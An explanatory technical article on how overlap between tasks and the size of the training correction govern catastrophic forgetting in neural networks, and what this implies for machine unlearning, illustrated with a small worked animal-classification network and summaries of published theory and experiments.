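# Why similarity between tasks governs forgetting, and what it implies for targeted removal

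## Forgetting and unlearning as two cases of one process

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities that can occur when a neural network is trained on something new. Machine unlearning is the deliberate removal of chosen data or knowledge that a network has learned. Researchers have mostly treated forgetting as a defect to prevent and unlearning as a tool for privacy, copyright and safety. In both, further training changes parameters that the network also uses for other things. The effect on those other things depends on how much the old and new material share, and on how large a correction the new training requires.

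### Shared weights in a small example

A neural network computes its output from an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Suppose a network has only three weights and should output 1 for an animal that can fly and 0 for one that cannot. Its input is three numbers, which show whether the animal has feathers, swims and has fur, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A sparrow is (1, 0, 0), a bat (0, 0, 1) and a penguin (1, 1, 0). The network multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Training on the sparrow and the bat, starting from weights of zero, ends at the weights (1, 0, 1), which give the right answer for both. No weight is used only for the sparrow, because the weight for feathers affects the output for every feathered animal.

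For the penguin this network outputs 1, and the right answer is 0. The residual is the target output under the new objective minus the network's current output, here −1. Training reduces this gap through gradient steps. The gradient lists how fast the error would grow as each weight increases, and a gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction. In this network, with half the squared residual as the error, the step multiplies the penguin's three numbers by the residual and a step size, then adds the results to the weights. With a step size of 0.5, the new weights are (0.5, −0.5, 1).

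| Animal | Feathers, swims, fur | Right answer | Output before | Output after | Cosine similarity to penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sparrow | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| Otter | 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bat | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A task is a set of inputs and their correct answers, learned in one training phase. The sparrow and the bat make up the first task, and the penguin is the second. Forgetting is the rise in error on an earlier task caused by later training. For example, the sparrow's output fell to 0.5 during the second phase, although that phase included no sparrows. Interference occurs when an update for one task worsens performance on another, and an improvement is called transfer. For example, the otter was never in the training data, but its output moved halfway to the right answer because the swimming weight it shares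 with the penguin needed the same correction.

Overlap is the extent to which two tasks or examples use the same internal features or parameters. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two lists of numbers (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The damage is proportional to the overlap multiplied by the residual. If the penguin's output had started at 0.2 instead of 1, the same step would have lowered the sparrow's output by only 0.1.

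A large network learns its own features. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives, and its output for a given input is that input's internal representation, or its activations. Two inputs that look unrelated to a person may have similar representations, and two that look related may have different ones. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) analysed a network that learns its features on a first task and then adjusts only its last layer on a second. This is the animal example with learned features instead of given ones. They proved an upper limit on how far the old outputs can move. The limit scales with the feature overlap multiplied by the size of the new task's error signal, so there is no forgetting without overlap. Overlap does not always cause forgetting, though. If the second task is identical to the first, the overlap is complete, but the network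 is only training further on the same task.

### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen identified the problem in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts their best-known experiment, in which they trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one until it answered all of them correctly, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. Accuracy on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent within five passes through the new ones, to 1 per cent after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in networks of other sizes and types.

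Researchers suspected that forgetting came from the single set of shared weights, which also allows a network to generalise to inputs it has never seen. French had proposed in the early 1990s that overlap between internal representations largely caused forgetting. He had reduced it by making those representations sparser, but this also made the networks generalise somewhat less well. The problem has persisted beyond the small networks of that period. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review published 35 years after the first experiments, still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the human ability to learn one thing after another.

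A network that gives wrong answers on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. French describes tests in which networks that seemed to have forgotten their first task relearned it very quickly, though later work found cases of more severe loss. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) note that a network can forget a task while information about the data remains recoverable from its weights, so catastrophic forgetting by itself does not meet their standard for deliberate removal.

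### The retrained reference

Much of the demand for unlearning came from data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often read Article 17 as also covering models trained on such data, a reading that remains in dispute. Scrapping a model because one person asked would be extreme, and retraining it after every request would be expensive, so unlearning researchers look for a cheaper way to change the existing model.

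The examples whose influence has to go form the forget set, and those whose influence should stay form the retain set. The standard for correct removal is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Two training runs with different random seeds end at slightly different weights, so Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compare probability distributions over models. A method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every set B of possible models,

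Pr[unlearned model in B] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in B] + δ,

and if the same holds with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, for instance, no outcome is more than about 11 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Setting both numbers to zero gives exact unlearning. For neural networks the only known exact methods involve retraining, either of the whole model or of the affected parts in a system built from separate models. Everything cheaper is approximate, usually with no known values of ε and δ.

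The reference can give a wrong answer on a forgotten example. Suppose the animal network has trained on the sparrow, the bat and the penguin until it fits all three, which gives the weights (1, −1, 1), and we want to remove the penguin. Retraining without it returns the weights to (1, 0, 1), and that network outputs 1 for a penguin. Correct unlearning here reproduces the mistake of a network that was never trained on a penguin, rather than producing a refusal or a random answer. It also changes the output for the otter from 0, which is correct, to 1. The otter was not in the training data, and the network had classified it correctly only because it had trained on the penguin.

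Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call an ability of this sort a derived capability. Their example is a model trained without permission on another model's written-out mathematical reasoning. If it refuses every question in that dataset but keeps the general skill it gained there, the data still influences it. True unlearning would also have to remove the skill, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. They accept that the retrained model may be less capable, or more prone to plausible errors, than its owner would like. On their account, a method designed to preserve an ability that came from the forget set may be useful, but it is not unlearning.

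### Removing examples and removing knowledge

Many unlearning requests target knowledge rather than particular examples. A developer may want a model to forget how to build a biological weapon, and a copyright holder may want it to forget a character. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish data-level unlearning, which aims to match a model that never trained on certain examples, from knowledge-level unlearning, which aims to erase everything a model could learn or derive from them. In the knowledge-level case, the forget set only partly covers the target, because similar information may appear elsewhere in the training data.

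A clean retrained reference may not exist for a body of knowledge. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with Spiderman. Removing every findable copyrighted picture of the character before retraining would still leave photographs of people in Halloween costumes in the training data. Removing everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue would take out far more than anyone intended. The reference therefore depends on what someone decides to remove. They also point to CommonCanvas, an image model that can still respond to the prompt "Mickey Mouse" with a picture, although its training data contained the character only in personal photographs.

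The benchmarks in use fall on both sides of this division. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) was designed to make a reference model easy to produce. GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers. A language model is trained on these profiles and must then forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, nothing else in the training data mentions them, so a model trained only on the remaining profiles shows what correct removal looks like. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) instead tests the removal of a whole range of hazardous knowledge using limited samples. It consists of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A method succeeds if it lowers accuracy on those questions with little loss on general tests, and its results are not compared with a retrained model.

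Success on the forget set can also be a poor guide to whether the model has lost the knowledge. For three language models and three forget sets, Jia and colleagues generated text that a model could learn from the forget set but whose representation was far from the forget set's. They scored both the forget set and the derived text in the same way after unlearning. The average scores differed by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1 per cent of cases, and in most of these cases the derived text showed less removal.

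Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for data-level removal and speak of suppression, editing or alignment elsewhere. Even if nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model to check a deletion, they argue, a claim of unlearning means the same thing, and a researcher without a retrained model should name the best available substitute. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors added qualifiers tied to stated guarantees. The broad usage is well established, and the distinction between data-level removal and the other goals matters more than the label. For example, zero correct answers on the forget questions is the ideal result for suppression but can count as a failure against a retrained reference, which may answer some of them correctly from what it learned elsewhere.

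### The standard procedures

Most approximate methods build on a few basic procedures.

- Gradient ascent reverses the usual training step and moves the weights so that error on the forget set rises. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) applies this to language models by negating the original training objective on the target text.
- Random relabelling assigns the forget examples new labels drawn at random and trains the network on them as though they were correct.
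- Fine-tuning on the retain set continues ordinary training on everything except the forget set. It relies on catastrophic forgetting to do the removal.
- Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on activations in a middle layer. In the description by Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, it pushes the activations of forget examples towards one fixed random vector and penalises any movement in those of retained examples.

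The size of the residual differs a good deal among unlearning methods. Relabelling trains the network to give a confident wrong answer where it previously gave a confident right one, so the residuals start large. Fine-tuning on the retain set uses examples the network already fits, so the residuals are small and do little to remove anything. Gradient ascent has no target value at which to stop, and Zhao and colleagues report that it tends to cause a large drop in general performance. A common remedy is to combine it with ordinary training on the retain set.

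Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, treat wanted and unwanted forgetting in one mathematical framework. Their model learns tasks in sequence, with a penalty for moving its weights away from their previous values, and may be asked at any point to erase an earlier task. One method they analyse relies on later tasks to reduce the old task's influence, without any targeted change to the weights. It then adds enough random noise to the published model to mask the remaining difference from a model retrained without the old task. This needs almost no storage but can hurt accuracy, particularly when the request concerns a recent task. A stronger penalty protects old knowledge, including any that someone later wants erased, so the best penalty for retention can be far from the best one for removal.

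Unlearning is therefore a further training phase that aims to reduce performance on the forget set. Any performance lost on what the removal should have left intact is collateral damage. A single gradient step can cause both. The animal network fits the sparrow, the bat and the penguin with weights (1, −1, 1). If the penguin is relabeled as 1, one gradient step of size 0.5 changes the weights to (1.5, −0.5, 1). The penguin's output is then 1, as in the retrained reference, but the sparrow's output rises to 1.5, compared with 1 in the reference.

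## How an update for one task changes another

A short training step for one task changes another task's loss by an amount that depends mainly on the slope and curvature of that loss, whatever the network's design. The loss is the number that training reduces, such as half the squared residual.

### The change in loss after one step

Let L_A be the loss on an earlier task A and L_B the loss on a new task B, and let g_A and g_B be their gradients at the network's current weights. A step on B with step size η changes the weights by Δ = −η g_B. To second order, the loss on A changes by

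ΔL_A ≈ −η (g_A · g_B) + ½ η² (g_Bᵀ H_A g_B).

Here H_A is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L_A. The gradient term, which contains g_A · g_B, depends on gradient alignment, or how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. The curvature term, which contains H_A, depends on how sharply A's loss bends in the direction of the step.

Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, defined transfer and interference by the sign of the inner product between two examples' gradients. A small step on either example improves the other if the inner product is positive (transfer) and makes it worse if the inner product is negative (interference). Examples that use separate weights can neither interfere with nor help each other. Riemer and colleagues therefore designed a training method that favours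 positive inner products, so that sharing weights is more likely to help, rather than trying to minimise sharing.

The otter in the animal network is a case of transfer. Before the penguin step, the penguin's loss gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the otter's is (0, 1, 1), so their inner product is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the gradient term is −0.5 and the curvature term is 0.125, so the otter's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The formula is exact here because this network's loss is quadratic in the weights.

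The network already gives the right answer for the sparrow, so the sparrow's loss gradient is zero, which makes the gradient term zero. The sparrow's loss still rises by 0.125, entirely because of the curvature term.

### Curvature after the old task is learned

In most studies of forgetting, training on task A has continued until its loss has almost stopped falling, so the gradient g_A is close to zero and the gradient term nearly vanishes for any new task. At a minimum of the loss, no direction curves downwards, so the curvature term is zero or positive. The damage to task A then depends on the length of the update and the curvature along it.

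Suppose A's loss depends on two weights, a and b, and equals ½(10a² + 0.1b²). Its minimum is at a = b = 0. Moving one unit from there along a raises the loss by 5, while moving one unit along b raises it by 0.05. Moving ten units along b raises the loss only as much as moving one unit along a. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor guide to forgetting unless we also know the direction.

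The gradient term matters again once training on B has moved the weights away from A's minimum. If we train on the penguin with a smaller step size of 0.25, the first step lowers the sparrow's output to 0.75. The sparrow's loss gradient is now (−0.25, 0, 0) and the penguin's is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Their inner product is −0.125, so the next step causes interference as Riemer and colleagues define it.

We can therefore explain the same damage in two ways. If we expand A's loss once, around the weights at the end of task A, we attribute nearly all of the damage to curvature. If we expand it again at every step, we attribute much of the damage to conflicting gradients, because A's gradient is no longer zero after the first step.

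### The change in the network's outputs

It is also possible to follow the outputs directly. In the frozen-feature model of Ramasesh and colleagues, where training on task B changes only the last layer, one step with squared error changes the output for an input x by

Δf(x) = η Σ Θ(x, x′) r(x′),

where the sum runs over the training examples x′ of task B and r(x′) is the residual of each. The kernel Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the features of x and x′. For the sparrow and the penguin it is 1, so a residual of −1 and a step size of 0.5 change the sparrow's output by −0.5. For the bat and the penguin it is 0, and the bat's output stays the same.

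Other loss functions replace the residual with the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, apart from the sign. Lemma 1 of Ramasesh and colleagues covers this general case:

|Δf(x)| ≤ η ‖Θ(x)‖ ‖∂L/∂f‖.

Here Θ(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and every new training example, ∂L/∂f is the vector of derivatives for those examples, and the double bars denote length. The inequality holds because the inner product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths. If every kernel value is zero, the output for x stays constant throughout training on B, so forgetting in this model requires overlap.

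It is not sufficient, because the residuals may be zero, or contributions from different new examples may cancel. The output may also move towards the right answer, as it did for the otter.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested the role of overlap by changing it artificially. They trained a small network to distinguish cars from planes, then froze its features and trained it to distinguish cats from horses. Before this second phase, they rotated the features of the cat and horse images to make them nearly perpendicular to those of the vehicle images. A large rotation greatly reduced forgetting, even though the last-layer weights still changed a lot. Large weight changes can therefore leave old outputs intact when they are in directions that the old task does not use.

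The kernel also explains why the gradient term can be near zero even when two tasks overlap. With squared error, the inner product of two examples' loss gradients equals r(x) r(x′) Θ(x, x′), where r is the residual. The sparrow's residual is zero before the penguin step, so the product is zero even though the kernel value is 1. A near-zero inner product between a well-learned task and a new one is therefore not evidence that the new task is harmless.

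### The NTK overlap matrix

The lemma limits the change for one input in one step. *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* (Doan, Bennani and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact formula for the change on a whole task after complete training on later tasks. The formula assumes a very wide network whose weights move so little that it behaves like a linear model. In this model, an input's features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to every weight, taken at the start of training. The inner products between inputs' features form the neural tangent kernel, or NTK.

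Doan and colleagues measure forgetting by the drift, the change in the network's outputs on the old task. They square the drift for each example and add up the results. This measure counts any change, including an improvement, so a higher value does not always mean more error.

The formula splits each task's features into principal components, which are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, each with a strength. In matrix notation, the features of task A are U_A Σ_A V_Aᵀ, where V_A holds the directions, Σ_A their strengths, and U_A how much of each component belongs to each example. With one later task B, the theorem becomes

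forgetting = ‖U_A Σ_A (V_Aᵀ V_B) M_B r_B‖².

We can check it on the animal network, with the sparrow and the bat as task A and the penguin as task B.

| Factor | Meaning | Value in the animal network |
|---|---|---|
| r_B | Residuals on the new task | −1 |
| M_B | Conversion of residuals into weight changes along B's components | 0.71 |
| V_Aᵀ V_B | Overlap matrix between the two sets of directions | 0.71 for the sparrow's direction, 0 for the bat's |
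| Σ_A | Strengths of the old task's components | 1 and 1 |

The factor U_A assigns the result to individual examples and does not change its length. Multiplying the factors gives a drift of −0.5 for the sparrow and 0 for the bat, so the total forgetting is 0.25. This agrees with the earlier calculation because one step of size 0.5 happened to fit the penguin completely.

**Importance of the old components.** A weight change along a strong component of task A moves the old outputs further than an equal change along a weak one. Σ_A provides this weighting in the formula. If the sparrow's component had a strength of 2 and nothing else changed, its drift would double.

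The singular values of the overlap matrix (the strengths of its components) are the cosines of the principal angles between the tasks. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in A's feature space and any direction in B's. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. The penguin's direction lies at 45 degrees to the plane that contains the sparrow and the bat, which gives a cosine of 0.71. Small angles allow more drift for a given correction, although in some linear models the worst-case damage occurs at intermediate angles.

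**Residual and correction.** If the residual r_B is zero, training on B changes nothing. The matrix M_B determines how large a weight change each part of the residual requires. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), a component of B with strength 0.1 multiplies its part of the residual by 10, because changing an output through a weak feature takes a large weight change. With a weight-decay setting of 0.1, the multiplier falls to about 0.9, but the model fits the new answers less closely.

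With several later tasks, the drifts add up before the total is squared, so a later task can undo earlier damage. Doan and colleagues also derived an upper limit from the smallest principal angle, which is reliable for a single later task. Their version for several later tasks adds up the squares of the separate drifts, so it can be too low. For example, two equal drifts of 1 produce a squared total of 4, but their separate squares add up to only 2.

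Their experiments support the role of overlap, though not every detail of the formula. In one test, a network learned to recognise handwritten digits over 15 tasks, with the images rotated a further 5 degrees in each. Accuracy on the first task fell less when the largest value of the overlap matrix was lower. In another sequence, each task shuffled the image pixels in a different random order, which left very little overlap. With ordinary training and the same network settings, average forgetting was 14.9 percentage points for the shuffled images and 29.6 for the rotated ones. The comparison does not isolate overlap, because the two sequences may also have produced different residuals.

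### Overlap times residual

Both formulas multiply a measure of overlap by the new task's residuals. "Overlap times residual" summarizes the formulas, but neither paper states it as a theorem. It leaves out the strengths of the components, the signs of the contributions and any cancellation between them. The summary is still useful because it separates two reasons a new task may do little harm to an old one. The network may represent the two tasks differently, or it may already perform the new task well.

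The product is how much an output changes. If the network fitted the old example exactly, its squared-error loss rises by half the square of that change, so doubling the residual doubles the change in output and quadruples the rise in loss. In a linear model with squared error, the curvature term equals half the sum of the squared changes in output, so both calculations give 0.125 for the sparrow.

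In unlearning, the trained model determines how much the forget set overlaps with other knowledge, but a developer can change the residual by choosing a different removal method.

### Alignment with the sharpest directions

In a large network, the loss on a well-learned task usually curves steeply in only a few of the very many directions in which the weights can move. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, found that updates for a new task lie along these directions much more than random updates would. They trained three kinds of image network on one tenth of the classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and then on another tenth. Nearly 10 per cent of the update for the second tenth, by squared length, lay along the 0.06 per cent of directions with the highest curvature for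 the first. A random update would place only about 0.06 per cent of its squared length there.

They measured this alignment by a number α, which is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. In the example with weights a and b, the average curvature is 5.05, so α is about 2 for a move along a and 0.02 for a move along b. At a minimum of the old loss,

forgetting ≈ ½ × α × (length of the update)² × (average curvature).

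In the experiments, α was around 1,000, so to second order the updates did about a thousand times as much damage as random updates of the same length. The curvature estimate followed the actual rise in loss well at the start of the new training. The gradient term alone captured little of the rise and sometimes predicted an improvement. The curvature estimate diverged from the measured loss as the weights moved further, so higher-order effects also contribute.

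Similar data cannot fully explain the alignment. Peng and colleagues also trained networks first on photographs and then on judging whether sentences are positive or negative in sentiment, and the updates still aligned with the sharp directions. Updates also aligned with these directions in a synthetic test where the new task's inputs were a random rotation of the old ones.

Their explanation is that learning the old task leaves weight matrices with low rank, so they transmit only a few directions strongly. The new task's inputs pass forwards through these matrices, and its error signals pass backwards through them. The old task's sharp directions depend on the same matrices, so the new gradient and the sharp directions end up in the same small part of the space of weights. A single-layer network has no other layers to produce this effect.

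They proved an approximate lower limit on α for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear operations between them. For 784 inputs and an old task with ten equally strong components, the limit is about 0.5 with one layer and 78 with two. In their experiments, α also rose sharply between one layer and two. The proof assumes that the new task is a random rotation of the old one and covers only the first step of training on the new task. Gradient projection, which removes selected directions from each update, lowered α from about 1,000 to about 100 in their experiments. This supports the link between alignment and forgetting in nonlinear networks.

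These results imply that measuring the overlap between two tasks requires examining the trained network as well as the datasets. Tasks with unrelated data can still conflict because the network processes both through the same few directions.

### Adding up gradient alignment during training

An expansion around the end of the old task becomes less accurate as the weights move away from that point. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, instead recalculate the gradients at every later step. Their cumulative gradient alignment is

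G = Σ η_t (g_A · g_t),

where η_t is the step size at step t, g_t is the new task's gradient, and both gradients use the weights at that step. The sum covers all later training, and the theory takes its average over random choices of data and training order.

Applying the one-step formula repeatedly, with the curvature at its largest possible value, gives an upper limit on the average rise in the old task's training loss:

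rise in loss ≤ −G + ½ β K² Σ η_t².

Here β is an upper bound on the curvature and K is an upper bound on the length of any example's gradient. A positive G lowers the limit and a negative G raises it. The result requires β and K to be finite, which may be a strong assumption for real networks, but it does not require a wide network, fixed features or a loss with a single valley.

The remaining term depends heavily on the step sizes. Suppose two tasks take 1,000 steps each and the initial step size is c. With a constant step size, the squared step sizes for the second task sum to 1,000c². If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t and restarts at the new task, the sum is less than 2c². If it keeps shrinking without a restart, the sum is at most 0.0005c². This last schedule protects the old task mainly by letting the network change very little.

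Zheng and colleagues measured the alignment in a network that learned CIFAR-100 as ten tasks of ten classes. Under constant step sizes, G was large and positive, particularly for the earlier tasks, which by itself would improve performance on old tasks. Forgetting was still generally worse than with shrinking step sizes, probably because large steps caused damage through curvature that outweighed the benefit of aligned gradients. When the step size kept shrinking across tasks, −G was much closer to the measured forgetting. Forgetting was then near zero, but average accuracy was the lowest of the three schedules.

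The inequality therefore sets an upper limit on damage, but G alone does not reliably predict the damage. The inequality also applies to the examples used in training. For new examples of an old task, Zheng and colleagues add the gaps between training and test loss. In their experiments, these gaps shrank when each task had more training data.

### When the features change

The frozen-feature lemma and the NTK theorem both assume that the features stay fixed during training on the new task. This is a good approximation in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values. In the rich, or feature-learning, regime, the network changes its internal representations substantially, and the overlap between tasks changes with them.

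Doan and colleagues checked their assumption of a constant kernel by tracking the kernel after each task. It kept moving away from its initial value on the handwritten digits, but on CIFAR-100, with smaller training sets, it stayed approximately constant after the first task. An overlap matrix computed at the start of training is therefore probably a better guide for CIFAR-100 than for the digits.

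*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) varied a setting that controls how much a network's features change. Across networks of different widths, forgetting rose from low to high as the networks moved from the lazy regime, where features change little, to the rich regime, where they change more. The fixed-feature formulas are thus most accurate where forgetting tends to be mild. Ordinary increases in width do not necessarily reduce forgetting. Ramasesh and colleagues varied the size of three kinds of image network by roughly a factor of ten and found little effect.

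Exact theory for the rich regime is still scarce. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) gives explicit bounds on forgetting for two-layer networks with a quadratic nonlinearity, but only in the lazy regime, and describes the extension to feature learning as a challenging open problem. The one-step formula remains valid for small steps in either regime if we recalculate the gradients and curvature as the weights change. A forecast based on a kernel measured before new training can fail, because the training may create overlap that was not there at the start.

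## Why intermediate similarity can be the worst case

In the 1920s, psychologists proposed that learning a second task harms people's memory of a first task most when the two are moderately similar. Under this hypothesis, people remember the first task best when the second is nearly identical to it. Memory worsens as similarity falls to an intermediate level, then partly recovers as the tasks become very different. Arnould, in *Skaggs-Robinson hypothesis*, traces the idea to a 1925 monograph by Skaggs and a 1927 article by Robinson. Rowe (1955), in *The Contiguity Principle and the Skaggs-Robinson Hypothesis*, noted that several studies had suggested parts of this pattern but no single experiment had demonstrated all of it.

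A similar pattern appears in simple linear models, where we can calculate it exactly. Forgetting is greatest when the tasks are moderately similar, and there is little of it when they are very similar or very dissimilar.

### Two examples at an angle

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses a linear model that learns tasks one after another. Its motivating example is a pedestrian detector for cars, trained first in one country and then in another. The streets look different, but a single detector could in principle work in both places. Similarly, the model assumes that one weight vector w\*, of length at most 1, gives the right answers for every task.

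The model is overparameterized, so many sets of weights fit each task. Training starts with all weights at zero and continues until the current task's error is zero. Gradient descent then ends at the set of weights that fits the task and is closest to where training on that task began.

Two weights and one example per task are enough to produce the hump. Let the examples be

x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (cos θ, sin θ).

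The inputs x₁ and x₂ both have length 1, and the angle between them is θ. Suppose w\* is (0, 1), so the right answer is 0 for x₁ and sin θ for x₂.

1. The starting weights (0, 0) already give the right answer for x₁, so training on task 1 changes nothing.
2. The output for x₂ is also 0, so the residual on task 2 is sin θ.
3. The shortest change that fits task 2 adds sin θ times x₂ to the weights.
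4. The inner product of x₁ and x₂ is cos θ, so the output for x₁ moves by cos θ sin θ.

The squared loss on task 1 rises from zero to cos²θ sin²θ.

| Angle | Overlap (cos θ) | Residual (sin θ) | Squared loss on task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10° | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 80° | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At 10 degrees, a change in the output for x₂ carries over almost fully to x₁, but the model's answer for x₂ is already nearly right, so the correction is small. At 80 degrees, the correction is large but hardly affects x₁. At 45 degrees, the overlap and the residual are both fairly large, and their product is highest.

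This choice of w\* is the worst case. The model learns whatever part of w\* lies along x₁ when it trains on task 1, so only the perpendicular part can leave a residual on task 2. That part is largest when all of w\* is perpendicular to x₁. Evron and colleagues average the loss over both tasks, and the loss on task 2 is zero after training, so their figures are half of those in the table, with a maximum of 0.125 for two tasks.

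The penguin in the animal network is an example of this worst case, with an angle of 45 degrees and a squared loss of 0.25 for the sparrow.

Tasks with many examples have several principal angles. The worst-case loss then depends on the angle with the largest cos²θ sin²θ. Evron and colleagues proved that a model avoids forgetting for every compatible set of answers exactly when each principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

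An average similarity score can therefore be misleading, because the harmful kind of intermediate similarity is partial alignment between directions, and the average can be intermediate without any. Suppose task 1 uses directions a and b, task 2 uses b and c, and all three directions are perpendicular. The tasks share half of their directions, so their average similarity is intermediate, but their principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees. Learning task 2 after task 1 causes no forgetting, because the model already has the right weight along b, and changing the weight along c does not affect task 1.

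The hump depends on three conditions:

- **Compatible labels.** One set of weights of moderate length can give the right answers for both tasks.
- **Spare capacity.** The model has many more weights than either task needs.
- **One pass.** The model learns each of the two tasks once.

### Overlap with a fixed residual

For two tasks without weight decay, Doan and colleagues' exact formula for forgetting is the same as Evron and colleagues', apart from the factor of one half, even though Doan and colleagues' conclusion seems to conflict with the hump. They concluded that the risk of forgetting increases as two tasks become more aligned, and Evron and colleagues describe this as a contradiction.

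The difference comes from the upper limit that Doan and colleagues derived from the smallest principal angle. For a single later task, it is

forgetting ≤ (largest strength of the old task)² × cos²(smallest principal angle) × (length of the correction)².

The correction is a separate factor. If we hold it fixed, the limit rises steadily with alignment. In the two-weight example, a fixed residual of 1 would give a squared loss of 0.97 at 10 degrees, 0.50 at 45 degrees and 0.03 at 80 degrees. But when the labels are compatible, the residual shrinks as the tasks become more similar, so the loss at 10 degrees is 0.03 instead of 0.97.

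Evron and colleagues give an example in which the limit on forgetting is far too high. A model with four weights first learns the answer 0.71 for the input (1, 0, 0, 0). The second task contains the same example and a new one, (0, 1, 0, 0), also with the answer 0.71. The smallest principal angle is zero, so the overlap factor is at its maximum. The residual is above zero because the model has not yet learned the new example. With the loss averaged over two tasks, the limit is 0.25, but actual forgetting is zero.

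The limit is too high because it combines an overlap in one direction with a residual in another. The tasks share only the direction that needs no correction. "Overlap times residual" is therefore accurate only if we apply it to each direction separately and then combine the results.

### Contradictory answers

The residual can stay large at small angles if the tasks require different answers for similar inputs. Suppose the right answer is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. After task 1, the weights are (1, 0) and the output for x₂ is cos θ. The residual on task 2 is then −(1 + cos θ), and the squared loss on task 1 after learning task 2 is

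cos²θ (1 + cos θ)².

| Angle | Worst case with compatible labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 4 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 3.82 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| 80° | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |

High similarity is no longer harmless here. At 0 degrees, the two inputs are the same, and the model replaces the answer 1 with −1. No set of weights can give both answers. At 10 degrees, one set of weights can still fit both tasks, but its length would have to be about 11.5, compared with 1.4 at 90 degrees. The model of Evron and colleagues limits the length of w\*, which rules out such cases. Compatibility therefore requires a solution of moderate length, not just any solution.

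Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, study tasks whose correct weights may differ. They draw the inputs for every task at random from the same distribution and measure similarity by the distance between those weights. They measure forgetting by error on new data, so it can be negative if later training improves performance on an old task. Forgetting cannot be negative as Evron and colleagues define it, because they measure error on training examples that the model had already fitted perfectly.

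For two tasks without noise in the answers, the average forgetting is

−r(1 − r)‖w₁\*‖² + (1 − r)‖w₂\* − w₁\*‖².

Here w₁\* and w₂\* are the true solutions, and r is 1 minus the number of training examples per task divided by the number of weights. Suppose both solutions have length 1 and each task has half as many examples as there are weights, so r is 0.5. Forgetting is then −0.25 if the solutions are the same, 0.75 if they are perpendicular and 1.75 if they are opposite. With two tasks, forgetting always rises with the distance between the solutions, so it does not peak at intermediate similarity.

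Lin and colleagues suggest that the tasks other researchers call intermediately similar may be ones that share features but need opposite weight changes. Such tasks cause more forgetting than tasks with no features in common. This may explain some observations, but forgetting can also peak at intermediate similarity without this conflict. In the two-weight example with compatible labels, the same w\* is correct for both tasks, so the distance between their true solutions is zero.

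Lin and colleagues also trained a convolutional network to decide whether an image of a handwritten digit belonged to a chosen set. The first task's set was 0 to 4, and the second task's set shared a varying number of digits with it. Forgetting fell as the number of shared digits increased. It was worst when the sets shared no digits, even though the images in the two tasks were as similar as they could be. The second set was then 5 to 9, so every image needed the opposite answer from before.

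In one case that Lin and colleagues analysed, the first two of four tasks use the same features, and the last two use features perpendicular to those. Making the solutions to the first two tasks less similar can reduce average forgetting. This is partly because the model keeps some of the first solution when it learns the second task, so it learns that task less well and has less performance to lose later. The average final error over all four tasks still increases as the solutions move apart.

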